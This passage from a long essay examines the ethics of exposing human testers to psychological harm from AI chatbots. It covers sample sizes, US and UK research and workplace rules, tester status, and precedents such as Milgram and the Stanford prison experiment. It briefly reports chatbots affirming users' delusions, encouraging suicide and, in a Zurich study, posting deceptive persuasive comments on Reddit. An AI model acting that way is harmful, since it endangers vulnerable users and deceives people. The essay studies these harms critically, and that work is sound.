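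Some people become psychotic or manic whatever software they use, so the 0.07% does not measure how much harm ChatGPT causes. A test for rare harm also needs a comparison group. If 0.07% of people would show signs of psychosis or mania anyway and a chatbot doubled the rate to 0.14%, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These calculations assume that testers resemble users, that the test lasts long enough and that the researchers notice every case. None of these assumptions is likely to be entirely true. Researchers usually screen out the people most at risk, so a test that finds no harm applies only to people who would have passed the screening. Someone in a delusional spiral may insist that nothing is wrong, so researchers can miss cases. If they noticed only half of the cases, the limit for 20 testers would double, to about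 28%.

Small human tests can find common harm, but they can't certify that a model is safe. If a chatbot harmed one user in five, a group of 20 would have a 98.8% chance of including at least one person it harmed. Small tests can also detect a modest average change, such as the rise in distress among the 20 South Korean volunteers who had a chatbot insult people like them.

Recruiting more people makes a test more sensitive but also increases the number it may hurt. If a chatbot does lasting harm to one user in 1,000, a study of 3,000 people would, on average, do lasting harm to three of them. For rare and severe harm, it is better to monitor people who already use the product, because even a large sample then exposes no one new to the risk.

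### Whether the answer would change anything

Answering some questions would not change what a developer should do. For example, a developer should fix a chatbot that encourages suicide no matter how few users it endangers.

Evidence from people is more valuable when a feature has real benefits. Memory across conversations makes a chatbot more useful but may also help a delusion persist from one day to the next. A warm manner comforts some users and may make others dependent. A developer needs some idea of how large each effect is to decide sensibly how much memory or warmth to allow.

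Supporters of human testing can add that the public will experience whatever effects a company fails to test for. This argument is serious if the company would delay or change the model in response to a bad result. Researchers can check this before testing by asking the company to write down which findings would lead to which decisions. If every possible finding leads to release on the same date, the test has no purpose that could justify a risk to the testers.

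A small sample also limits which decisions a test can support. Finding harm in three of 20 testers is a good reason to hold a model back. If the test finds no harm, that may justify a somewhat larger or longer study, but it is a poor reason to release the model.

### The argument applied to four questions

Researchers can test whether a model affirms a delusion without exposing human testers, because the question is about the model. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who moves from odd experiences into psychosis. Four models never treated the user's state as a possible clinical problem. The two versions of GPT-5.1 recognized it but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

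*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the published version of the SIM-VAIL test, covers subtler forms of the same behaviour. One of its simulated users has psychosis and trusts only the chatbot to be honest. In a study summarized by Psychiatric News, researchers needed only written psychotic prompts to find that every version of ChatGPT they tested gave inappropriate replies too often. Such studies expose no testers, but their reviewers still need protection.

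**Does a warning reduce reliance?** Answering this requires real people, because simulated users are too unlike them. None of the experiments described above tested a warning. A fairly simple and safe study could give people quiz questions or imaginary medical cases, along with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, and show a warning to a random half of the participants. Researchers would then measure how often people follow the wrong advice. If 60% follow it without the warning and 50% with it, about 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

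The result would help a developer decide whether to keep the warning or try something stronger, so all four premises hold. But it would apply mainly to trust in a chatbot's answers. A person who can't sleep without talking to a companion chatbot may already know that it is a machine. A study of emotional reliance would have to follow people for weeks and record how often they return.

**Does a month of use weaken the sense of self?** This question is also about people, and existing evidence barely addresses it. Deng's study lasted two weeks and measured mood and depression. Moore and colleagues also cite a paper by Kirk and others (2025) on how the effects of relationships with AI depend on dose and exposure. That paper is closely related but doesn't settle the question.

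Researchers could begin by following people who already plan to start using a companion app. They would ask each person how clear and consistent their view of themselves is before the first conversation, after a month and several months later. If the answers were not alarming, a trial could ask half of a new group to wait a month before starting. The trial should use an ordinary product with ordinary settings. It could detect a modest average change, which might persuade a developer to limit memory or session length, but it would probably miss a severe reaction in one out of 1,000 users.

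**Does a deliberately destabilizing persona cause lasting harm?** To test this, a researcher would instruct a chatbot to undermine people's sense of who they are. The question is about people, and no existing study answers it. But the experiment can't be made safe, because it could show lasting harm only by causing it. Stopping at the first sign of trouble would protect the testers but leave the question unanswered.

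The answer would also change little, because a developer can decide against releasing such a persona without measuring the damage. It would be more useful to learn whether an ordinary model ever drifts into this behaviour, which researchers can investigate with simulated users and donated logs. Courts and clinicians do have reasons to know how long the harm lasts. Researchers can find out by following up with people whom a chatbot has already harmed, and with their families, after six months or a year.

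## When a tester counts as a research subject

An ethics board can weigh the risk to testers only if someone asks it to, and AI researchers seldom report asking. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) cites a count of 703 papers that used crowdworkers and appeared at leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 mentioned an ethics review or an exemption from one. Much of that work, such as labelling parts of speech, was probably harmless. A tester's status matters a great deal when the work can cause harm, because a research subject is entitled to independent review, informed consent and the freedom to stop, while a worker has whatever protection labour law and the contract provide.

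### What American and British rules cover

The main American rule is *Protection of Human Subjects* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). Its core part is known as the Common Rule, because many federal agencies share it. Three of its definitions decide most questions about testers:

- **Research** is a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".
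- A **human subject** is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. A person also counts if the researcher obtains or uses their identifiable private information.
- **Minimal risk** means that the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

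An intervention can be a change to someone's environment, so no researcher has to be in the room. For example, a researcher would be intervening if they instructed a chatbot to flatter a woman and recorded what she came to believe about herself.

Minimal risk is harder to apply. So many people now talk to chatbots that a developer could argue that anything a released product does is part of daily life, and the definition does not specify whose daily life it means. The argument is reasonable for half an hour with an ordinary product on ordinary settings, but unconvincing for a persona built to feed delusions, which few people ordinarily encounter. It would also make a product's existing harms the baseline for judging the risk of testing it. This matters because a board may waive informed consent only if the risk is minimal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy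 for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the waiver must also leave subjects' rights and welfare unharmed, and the research must be impracticable without the waiver.

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. This can include research at companies, since guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies to every type of institution that takes part in research the department supports. HHS also allows American institutions to extend their commitment to follow the rule to all their research on people, whoever pays for it. But an AI company that tests its own model with its own money is generally outside the rule. Other requirements can still apply. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical studies of the products it regulates, which could include a chatbot sold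 as a treatment, and a Maryland law applies the federal standards to all research on people in that state.

Where the rule doesn't apply, the person who wants to do a study may also decide whether it needs review. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) was written by the founder of a company that helps brands become more visible in AI replies, and it analysed conversation records the company already held. The paper claims no ethics approval or exemption and leaves any required decision to its author. That study was low-risk and used de-identified records with consent, but a company could also decide for itself whether a study involving a month of conversations with a manipulative persona needs review.

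The United Kingdom has no single equivalent of the Common Rule. Statutes require ethical approval for some research, such as clinical trials of medicines and certain studies of adults who cannot consent, and the National Health Service has its own review system for research on its patients. For other research, the requirement for review comes mostly from universities and funders. A British company that tested a companion chatbot on healthy adults would therefore usually have no legal duty to seek ethical review.

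Government testers can still choose to have their work reviewed. An Oxford University committee and the Research Assurance Board of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants consented to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A professional association can also review experiments. The German Association for Experimental Economic Research approved the one in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), and a similar service might suit small AI companies that have no review board.

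### When product testing becomes research

Companies can describe red-teaming as quality assurance, which is often accurate. HHS has guidance on how to distinguish quality assurance from research in hospitals, though it is not binding and predates the current version of the rule. Under that guidance, a hospital is not doing research if it adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks whether errors have fallen, but it may be if it tries an untested treatment partly to establish how well it works. Plans to publish don't determine whether a project is research, since people publish accounts of many things that aren't research and sometimes do research they never publish.

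Universities have adapted this guidance. The University of Illinois allows its use outside health care and requires review once a local project becomes a study of human subjects. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* lists signs that a project is really research, including random assignment, a rigid protocol, funding from an organization with a commercial interest in the results, and more than minimal risk.

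By these standards, someone who checks whether last week's update stopped a chatbot from claiming to be conscious is doing quality assurance. A company that randomly assigns testers to one of two companion personas for a month and measures their loneliness is probably doing research, whatever it calls the project. The company could argue that it only wants to choose between two products, not to produce general knowledge. That argument is plausible if the choice is between two greetings, but weaker if the test could show that a persona with memory makes people lonelier, because that finding would matter well beyond one product.

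### Information from a tester and information about one

Red-teamers can also fall outside the definition because the researchers are studying a model. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information *about* a crowdworker from information that comes *from* one. A worker who labels the verbs in a sentence supplies information about the sentence. Researchers often do such labelling themselves without becoming subjects of their own study, so a crowdworker who does the same job is an extra member of the research team. Kaushik and colleagues argue that if every contribution made someone a subject, every scientist in every laboratory would be one.

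They discuss a case very close to red-teaming, in which crowdworkers provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train a safer one. The workers may not have been subjects, because the information they supplied was about the chatbot. But the researchers also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language, and a later study could use the data to infer which workers were inclined to write offensive messages, or were good at writing them.

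Ethics boards disagree about when someone counts as a research subject. Whittier College's board holds that interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside human subjects research. Loyola University's board includes any study in which researchers interact with participants and publish the data.

Kaushik's distinction works well for a tester playing a role, but the company can no longer rely on it once the tester's own reactions become data. When doctors measure patients' blood pressure to learn about a drug, the readings are still about the patients. Similarly, a company that asks exposed testers how attached they feel to a persona obtains information about the testers, even if it only wants to learn about the persona. The ethics board at KAIST, a South Korean university, approved the study by Kim and colleagues in which volunteers provoked a chatbot into insulting people like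 them and then reported their distress.

Such a study would be unlikely to qualify for the American exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". These have to be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The exemption also excludes deception unless participants agree beforehand to be misled. Some red-teaming is also not brief. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

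A tester's status can change during a project. Suppose a team is checking a persona for factual errors and notices that two testers have grown fond of it. A supervisor who asks how they are in order to decide whether they should stop is looking after staff. But if the team starts collecting all the testers' answers to learn how the persona affects users, it is studying people. Under the Common Rule, researchers who begin a project without intending to involve human subjects and later want to involve them need a review board's approval first, unless the new work is exempt.

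Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team can collect conversations from workers and release them without names, and another can analyse what the conversations reveal about the workers. The two projects might not need review, although a single team doing both would. Removing names protects the workers' privacy but doesn't help those whom a conversation has already upset. Kaushik and colleagues would add the word "releases" to the definition, so that collecting data for release would need approval. They also want boards to judge related studies together, since one team could otherwise split its work into two applications.

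Their amendment would leave a larger problem in place, which is that testers who face the same danger can be classified differently. Two people might each spend a month talking, as themselves, to the same manipulative persona. If one also fills in a weekly mood questionnaire for the study and the other only reports the model's faults, the first is a subject and the second probably is not. A company could therefore avoid the duty to seek review by never asking testers how they feel, which would make the test less safe.

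### Why being staff is not an exemption

The definition of a human subject applies to employees too. Kaushik's comparison between researchers and crowdworkers depends on the activity, not on who performs it, so if an outsider who reports her own reactions is a subject, a salaried engineer who does the same is also one.

Researchers who test AI systems on themselves do not always count as human subjects. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), researchers used their own accounts to examine how AI browser assistants track people, and an ethics board decided that this did not involve human subjects. The decision makes sense because they were recording what the assistants did with data. The same reasoning would not cover a researcher who recorded her own growing attachment to a chatbot.

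Organizations have reason to take more care when the testers are their own employees. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be in no position to refuse a red-teaming request, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. An employee's consent to a manager's request is less reliable than the consent of a stranger who answers an advertisement.

### What workplace law adds

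Kaushik and colleagues would rely on employment and workplace safety law to protect crowdworkers who are not research subjects. In the United States, the main statute is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and later regulations place wider duties on employers.

| | US research rule | US workplace law | British workplace law |
|---|---|---|---|
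| Who deals with the risk beforehand? | Researchers and an ethics board | The employer, for recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm | The employer, who must assess risks to staff and to others its work affects, including risks to mental health |
| Who may refuse? | Any subject, at any time, without penalty | Employees, mainly when they reasonably fear death or serious injury | Workers who reasonably believe they face serious and imminent danger |
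| Who pays for an injury? | Nobody has to; above minimal risk, subjects must learn whether compensation or treatment is available | Usually the employer's insurance, without proof of fault, but many states restrict claims for purely psychological injury | Usually the employer's insurance, if the employer was negligent |
| Who is poorly covered? | Testers whose reactions are not data, and most people in privately funded tests | Contractors and most volunteers | Contractors and volunteers who want to refuse or claim |

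Research ethics gives testers a stronger right to leave than workplace law does, but workplace law gives employees a better chance of compensation. An employee who is also a research subject should have both protections. A tester who becomes dependent on a companion persona may get little help from either, because the injury isn't physical, builds up gradually and may be hard to trace to work.

American contractors and volunteers have the least protection. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, expect the hazards of red-teaming to vary widely with how companies organize the labour, and note that confidentiality agreements often hide the practice from researchers. According to Gillespie and colleagues, protections become harder to assert when companies split the work into small pieces for people around the world. Instead of money, some outside experts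 receive prestige, job opportunities or credits for using the model. The law doesn't guarantee these contractors and volunteers a risk assessment, a right to stop without losing pay, or someone who will pay for treatment, so their contracts have to.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a company hires a freelancer to talk to a companion persona every evening for three weeks, as herself, and to report unsuitable replies. On a strict reading, she is not a research subject, because the company analyses only the replies. If the company also gives her a questionnaire about her attachment to the persona and uses her answers as results, she is a subject. The company should treat her as one in both cases and obtain independent review, because the conversations put her at risk with or without the questionnaire. If she had instead played an invented character for an hour at a time, she would be a worker,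 and a contract with proper safeguards would be more suitable than independent review.

Volunteers who submit prompts at a public red-teaming event so that others can judge the replies are not research subjects. They become subjects if the organizers study them, for example by comparing how men and women attack a model. Kaushik's amendment would also require review if the organizers of a covered event planned to release conversations that others could use to study the volunteers. When children take part in covered research, additional rules apply, including requirements for a parent's permission.

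Organizers should offer walk-in volunteers only tests in role, and keep exposed tests for studies that a board has approved, because organizers usually know nothing about a volunteer's mental health and have no way to check on them a month later.

A clinician who plays a suicidal patient and judges the model's replies is part of the research team. Her expert judgments, like a crowdworker's labels, provide information about the model. If researchers measure how far several clinicians agree when rating the same replies, the clinicians are probably still colleagues, because the purpose is to check the ratings. They would become subjects if the study examined how well clinicians spot dangerous replies or how playing the patient affected them. A clinician still needs support despite her professional training, and if she is a freelance consultant, she needs the same contractual safeguards as any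 other contractor.

People who never agreed to test anything have the strongest claim to be research subjects. Suppose a developer secretly gives half its users a model with a warmer persona and measures how often they return, to learn whether warmth makes people dependent. The developer has changed the users' environment to obtain information about them, as Facebook did in its experiment on users' emotions, published in 2014. The Common Rule would probably not bind a private company here, but ethically the users are still research subjects. A review board could not properly waive their consent, because the developer suspects that the persona causes dependence and so can't call the risk minimal. The developer should recruit people who agree to take part.

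Bringing in a university might not protect the users. If the company runs the experiment and shares only anonymous results, the HHS guidance suggests that the university's analysis involves no human subjects, as long as its researchers had no part in obtaining the data. The university's board would then have nothing to review, even though the users had already been through the experiment.

### Current proposals for review

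Publication rules offer a modest check. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors complete a checklist, which *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduces. The checklist covers whether participants faced risks, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether a review board or its equivalent approved the study. It also cites the conference's code of ethics, under which workers should receive at least the minimum wage of the data collector's country.

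However, authors fill in the checklist after the testing is over, and they can answer that it doesn't apply. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* gives that answer on the grounds that its labels came from internal review. That is reasonable for a paper about reasoning, but a team that reads conversations about suicide all day could give the same answer. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* also declares no human subjects, although its authors had to read disturbing output.

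The Congressional Research Service asks whether the Common Rule should change for research that uses people's private information to develop AI. Such a change would concern the people whose data a developer reuses and would do little for testers.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition is a newer body with a broader interest in psychological harm. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced in February that it was joining the launch of the body that became the coalition. The coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the conference as a gathering of psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups. The coalition announced the outcome in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026).

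According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), participants agreed on seven urgent areas for research, including identity, dependence and acute mental illness. Policy, legal and public health organizations also committed to work with academic psychologists on frameworks for safety testing. None of the seven areas concerns the people who do the testing. The agenda will probably increase demand for exposed testers, because questions about identity and dependence are among the hardest to answer without them. The testing frameworks would therefore be a sensible place to require ethical review.

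Companies do not have to wait for such a framework. The Common Rule already describes a workable review board. It has at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, and no member may review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. An AI company could set up such a board or pay an independent one. To avoid the gap in the legal definition, the company should seek review whenever people will talk as themselves to a model that may harm them, whether or not anyone plans to record how they feel.

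## Precedents from research that risked psychological harm

Few ethics boards have reviewed a study that exposes testers to possible psychological harm from an AI model. But for decades, psychologists and psychiatrists have run studies that distressed volunteers, sometimes deliberately, and boards can learn from what happened to those volunteers.

### The test for approval

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) sets the American test for approving research on human subjects. Researchers must use sound methods that minimize risk and do not expose anyone to it unnecessarily. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefit to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. Researchers must also select subjects fairly and add safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence.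 Having willing volunteers does not make up for failing the test. Under UC Davis' *Risks and Benefits of Research*, a board cannot approve research whose risks it judges unreasonable.

The three principles behind the test come from *The Belmont Report* (1979), which a national commission wrote for the predecessor of HHS. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain consent and to protect people who are less able to decide for themselves. Beneficence requires them to avoid harm and to weigh risks against benefits. Justice requires them to distribute the burdens of research fairly.

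The commission also asked boards to consider whether a study needs human subjects at all. If a study carries a significant risk of serious impairment, boards should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, usually a likely benefit to the subject or, in rare cases, clear evidence that the person is taking part freely. Testers seldom gain anything except pay, which boards do not normally count as a benefit. The case for exposing them to risk therefore depends on the value of the knowledge and on how freely they volunteered.

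Selecting testers fairly is difficult. The Belmont Report warns against choosing people because they are easy to find or manipulate. The commission behind it had in mind the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment was available. The warning is relevant to AI companies, whose easiest recruits are their own contractors. Yet the users whose reactions matter most, such as people with a history of psychosis, are also the ones a test could hurt most. Under the report, less burdened people should accept the risks first, unless the research directly concerns the vulnerable group's condition. A developer could invoke that exception but would still have to show that involving such people is appropriate, which would be difficult before anyone had tried the study on people at lower risk.

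### Milgram's obedience experiments

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes 40 men who came to a Yale laboratory for what they thought was a study of memory. The experimenter told each man to give a learner in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. If a subject hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prepared prods, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

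Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and three had what Milgram called uncontrollable seizures, one so violent that he stopped the session.

The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that it was unethical for Milgram to put people through such stress and humiliation. According to a textbook from Macmillan, Milgram replied that he had not set out to create stress and that it was actually his results that disturbed people. He had some reason to be surprised, since 14 Yale students he asked to predict the outcome expected, on average, that only 1.2% of people would obey to the end. But surprise can excuse only the early sessions, because Milgram recruited 780 people in all and knew what to expect for most of them.

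In Milgram's follow-up a year later, 84% of the participants said they were glad to have taken part and 1.3% said they were very sorry, according to The Open University. Later evidence is less reassuring. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Brannigan, 2013) reviews the work of Gina Perry, a journalist who spent four years on Milgram's archives and interviewed former subjects. She found that about 600 people had left the laboratory believing they had really shocked a man. One checked the death notices in the local newspaper. Another, Herb Winer, a Yale colleague of Milgram's, still remembered the experiment vividly nearly 50 years later.

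Perry could trace only a few former subjects, and those with painful memories may have been more willing to talk, so her interviews can't be used to estimate how common lasting distress was. Brannigan calls the evidence anecdotal for this reason. Milgram's survey could understate harm, because a few people could have been badly hurt even though the average was high. People can also be glad they took part and still have been harmed. Winer came to admire Milgram but never forgave him. A psychiatrist interviewed some subjects afterwards, but only 32 of the 120 whom the project invited came.

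No ethics board had assessed these risks in advance. The dispute helped persuade funders that somebody should, particularly when researchers deceive their subjects. The Belmont Report later accepted incomplete disclosure only if the research truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing. Milgram's experiments would fail the condition on risk and, for most subjects, the condition on debriefing.

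The psychologist Jerry Burger obtained approval for a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiments, published in 2009. He stopped every participant at 150 volts, before the most stressful part, and excluded applicants who seemed likely to react badly. Commenting on the study, Miller welcomed the chance to revive research that had nearly stopped for decades. But he thought it was unclear how well Burger's safeguards worked, and that most researchers would find them impractical.

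### The Stanford prison experiment

In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues turned a basement corridor at Stanford University into a mock prison. From more than 70 applicants they picked two dozen male students who seemed especially stable, and assigned them at random to be guards or prisoners for up to two weeks. The team dressed the prisoners in smocks, put chains on their ankles and had the guards call them by number. *Reflections on the Stanford Prison Experiment*, by Zimbardo, Maslach and Haney, reports that the guards soon began stripping prisoners, waking them several times a night and shutting them in a dark closet. Five prisoners left early, the first after 36 hours of worsening distress, and Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days.

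The Stanford Prison Experiment is the closest precedent for identity destabilization. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* that the prisoners "experienced a loss of personal identity" and became passive, dependent and depressed. The loss was partly intentional, since the researchers used uniforms and numbers to make people feel less like individuals. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page on the project's website states that extensive follow-up testing found no lasting trauma. However, the original report mentions a questionnaire about a month after the experiment, which is rather early to rule out lasting harm.

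Even the number of breakdowns is uncertain. The first prisoner to leave told the journalist Ben Blum, for a 2018 article, that he had faked his collapse to get out. Zimbardo and colleagues themselves describe later prisoners who escaped by acting "crazy". Faked breakdowns make the experiment weaker evidence of psychological damage, but they also suggest that these prisoners did not understand they could simply leave. The project's website maintains that prisoners could quit through established procedures and mostly forgot or misunderstood this.

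Prisoners who scored higher on a test of rigid, authority-accepting attitudes tended to stay longer (a rank correlation of 0.898, though among very few people). Similarly, a tester who completes every session may be the one least willing to contradict the person in charge.

Stanford's review committee had approved the plan with minor conditions. The researchers had to alert the student health service and, because the basement had only one way out, provide fire extinguishers. The guards later used the extinguishers as weapons against the prisoners. Stanford Magazine's *The Menace Within* quotes Zimbardo as saying that neither the committee nor his team "could have imagined" how the guards would behave. That claim has looked weaker since 2019, when the researcher Thibault Le Texier reported from the project's archives that the staff had coached the guards to be tough. In 1973 the American Psychological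 Association concluded that the experiment had met its existing standards, but later revised them to prohibit such simulations.

About 100 outsiders saw some part of the prison, including parents, a priest and several psychologists, but the study continued. It ended because Christina Maslach visited on the fifth evening and told Zimbardo that what he was doing to the students was terrible. Maslach was a psychologist who had just finished her doctorate and was in a relationship with him. She attributes her reaction to arriving late and having no role in the study. Zimbardo thinks he should have stopped on the second day. He blames his failure to do so on being both the lead researcher and the prison's superintendent, because as superintendent he wanted to keep the prison running. A product manager who supervises testers while trying to meet a release date has a similar conflict.

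### Provoking psychosis and withdrawing treatment

Doctors sometimes bring on symptoms to study them, as when a cardiologist puts a patient with chest pain on a treadmill. In the 1990s psychiatrists did the same with psychosis. Hoping to learn how schizophrenia works, they gave people with the illness small doses of the anaesthetic ketamine, which temporarily made their symptoms worse. They also gave it to people without schizophrenia. In *Association of Ketamine-Induced Psychosis With Focal Activation of the Prefrontal Cortex*, researchers induced an acute psychotic state in 17 healthy volunteers and scanned their brains.

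Critics objected that the patients gained nothing, might be too ill to give valid consent and could suffer lasting damage. The evidence on lasting damage is mostly reassuring. *Long term outcome of patients who receive ketamine during research* (2001) concludes that, under careful safeguards, the drug caused patients little distress and did not alter the course of their illness. An earlier group of 14 patients with schizophrenia had received ketamine for anaesthesia, in doses more than ten times as high, and showed no lasting psychological harm a month later. But that group was so small that, at the usual confidence level, the result is compatible with a rate of harm of almost one in five.

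Withholding treatment seems to have been more dangerous. In some studies, researchers took patients off their medication or gave them a placebo. California Healthline's *Mentally Ill* summarizes a *Boston Globe* investigation that found about 850 seriously ill patients with schizophrenia had received placebos over a decade. At least one died by suicide, and up to 70% had to withdraw from the trials. The placebo may not have caused the suicide, since people with schizophrenia have a raised risk of suicide even on medication, but relapse is a foreseeable result of withholding a drug that works.

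The National Institute of Mental Health suspended some of its psychosis studies and began to review its funding of such research. Two campaigners, Adil Shamoo and Vera Hassner Sharav, wanted a moratorium on all studies that induced psychosis or withdrew medication, according to Media Awareness Project's *US Agency Curbs Psychosis Tests, Reviews Funding*. Donald Rosenstein, a psychiatrist at the institute, defended such studies in *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies*, his May 1998 testimony to a national bioethics commission. He acknowledged that many people react emotionally when they first hear of this research and that it raises legitimate ethical questions, but he wanted the commission to evaluate the studies in context. In its report that December, the commission did not recommend a ban but called for review boards to apply heightened scrutiny to studies that provoke symptoms, withdraw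 treatment rapidly or use placebos.

Ketamine research is only a limited precedent for inducing delusions with a chatbot. A doctor knows the dose and can stop the infusion, and the drug wears off within hours whatever the patient believes. There is no predictable point at which a persuasive idea wears off, and a tester who goes home half convinced that she has a cosmic mission can continue with a chatbot on her own account that evening.

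### Upsetting films and questions about trauma

Psychologists also show healthy volunteers distressing films to induce a mild, temporary version of one PTSD symptom, flashbacks. In *Can Playing the Computer Game "Tetris" Reduce the Build-Up of Flashbacks for Trauma?* (2009), Emily Holmes and colleagues showed 40 people a 12-minute film with scenes of injury and death. Thirty minutes later, half of them played Tetris for ten minutes while the others sat quietly. Over the next week, those who had played recorded fewer involuntary memories of the film in their diaries.

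The study suggested a simple way to help people after real trauma, so its findings had obvious value. The risk was modest, since such memories usually fade within days and many people choose to watch comparable scenes. Boards have approved many similar studies. But these studies typically exclude people with a relevant psychiatric history. The film also isn't about the person watching it, so it is easier to put out of mind than a chatbot telling a tester that her marriage is a sham.

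There is far more evidence on how being asked about their own traumas affects people. Anna Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *Does It Hurt to Ask?*, pooled results from 70 samples with nearly 74,000 participants. Taking part caused some immediate distress, but on average the distress was not extreme, and people generally did not regret participating. Those with a history of trauma or PTSD became more distressed than others, but they also mostly found the experience worthwhile.

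For *Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards* (2012), Elizabeth Yeater and colleagues randomly assigned 504 students to complete either questionnaires about trauma and sex or ordinary cognitive tests. The questionnaires produced more negative emotion than the tests, but students rated them as less distressing than the normal stresses of life.

These findings matter for testers mainly because they show that companies have little reason to avoid asking about nightmares or distress for fear that the questions will cause harm. They are much weaker evidence that talking to a manipulative model is safe, because a questionnaire covers memories the person already has and isn't designed to change their beliefs.

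### Influence without consent online

Facebook's experiment shows how little researchers may learn about harm even from an enormous sample. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report that when users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, a tiny effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.02).

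A tiny average effect probably means most people were unaffected, but it can't rule out harm to a few. The researchers counted words without asking anyone how they felt, so they could not have recognized a depressed user who had a terrible week. They treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Cornell University, where one author worked, had decided the project did not need review by its board because Facebook had run the experiment. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

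In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the reader's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. According to a draft of the results, the AI's comments changed people's minds between three and six times as often as human ones.

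The university's ethics committee had warned beforehand that the project was exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. When the forum's moderators complained in spring 2025, the university at first replied that risks such as trauma were minimal, although nobody had measured them. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter review, and the researchers decided not to publish.

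The Reddit experiment fails the first part of the approval test because researchers could have studied the question with less risk, though the risk to any one user may well have been small. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on copies of the forum's old discussions without deceiving its members. Researchers can also recruit people who consent beforehand, as in the persuasion experiment that the UK AI Security Institute's board approved. A board that finds a study fails this part of the test doesn't have to decide whether the knowledge was worth the risk.

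### Infection challenge trials

In medical challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, usually to test a vaccine or to see how a disease develops. Ethics boards accept this when the illness is treatable and likely to be brief, and when doctors understand it well enough to know what to expect.

Jupiter Adams-Phipps and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety*, identified 308 human challenge studies with 15,046 volunteers. In the 187 studies that reported on serious adverse events, 0.2% of participants had one caused by the infection. This safety record is good but incomplete, because many of the studies did not report on such events.

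The first challenge trial for COVID-19 did not fully meet the usual conditions, because the researchers could not promise a cure or rule out lasting symptoms. But so many young adults had already caught the disease that the researchers could estimate the risks before exposing anyone. In 2021 a team led by Imperial College London put the virus into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 and kept them in hospital for at least two weeks. Eighteen became infected, and none fell seriously ill. Thirteen temporarily lost some or all of their sense of smell, and in three it had not returned to normal after 90 days.

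Applied to the psychological precedents, the three conditions separate fairly tolerable studies from identity destabilization.

| Deliberate effect | Brief? | Treatable? | Well understood beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection in a challenge trial | Usually days or weeks | Usually | Yes, for the infections that researchers choose |
| Intrusive memories after a film | Usually days | Seldom needs treatment | Fairly well, in healthy people |
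| Psychosis from a small dose of ketamine | Usually hours | Doctors can stop the drug | The immediate effects, yes |
| Identity destabilization from a chatbot | No | No established treatment | No |

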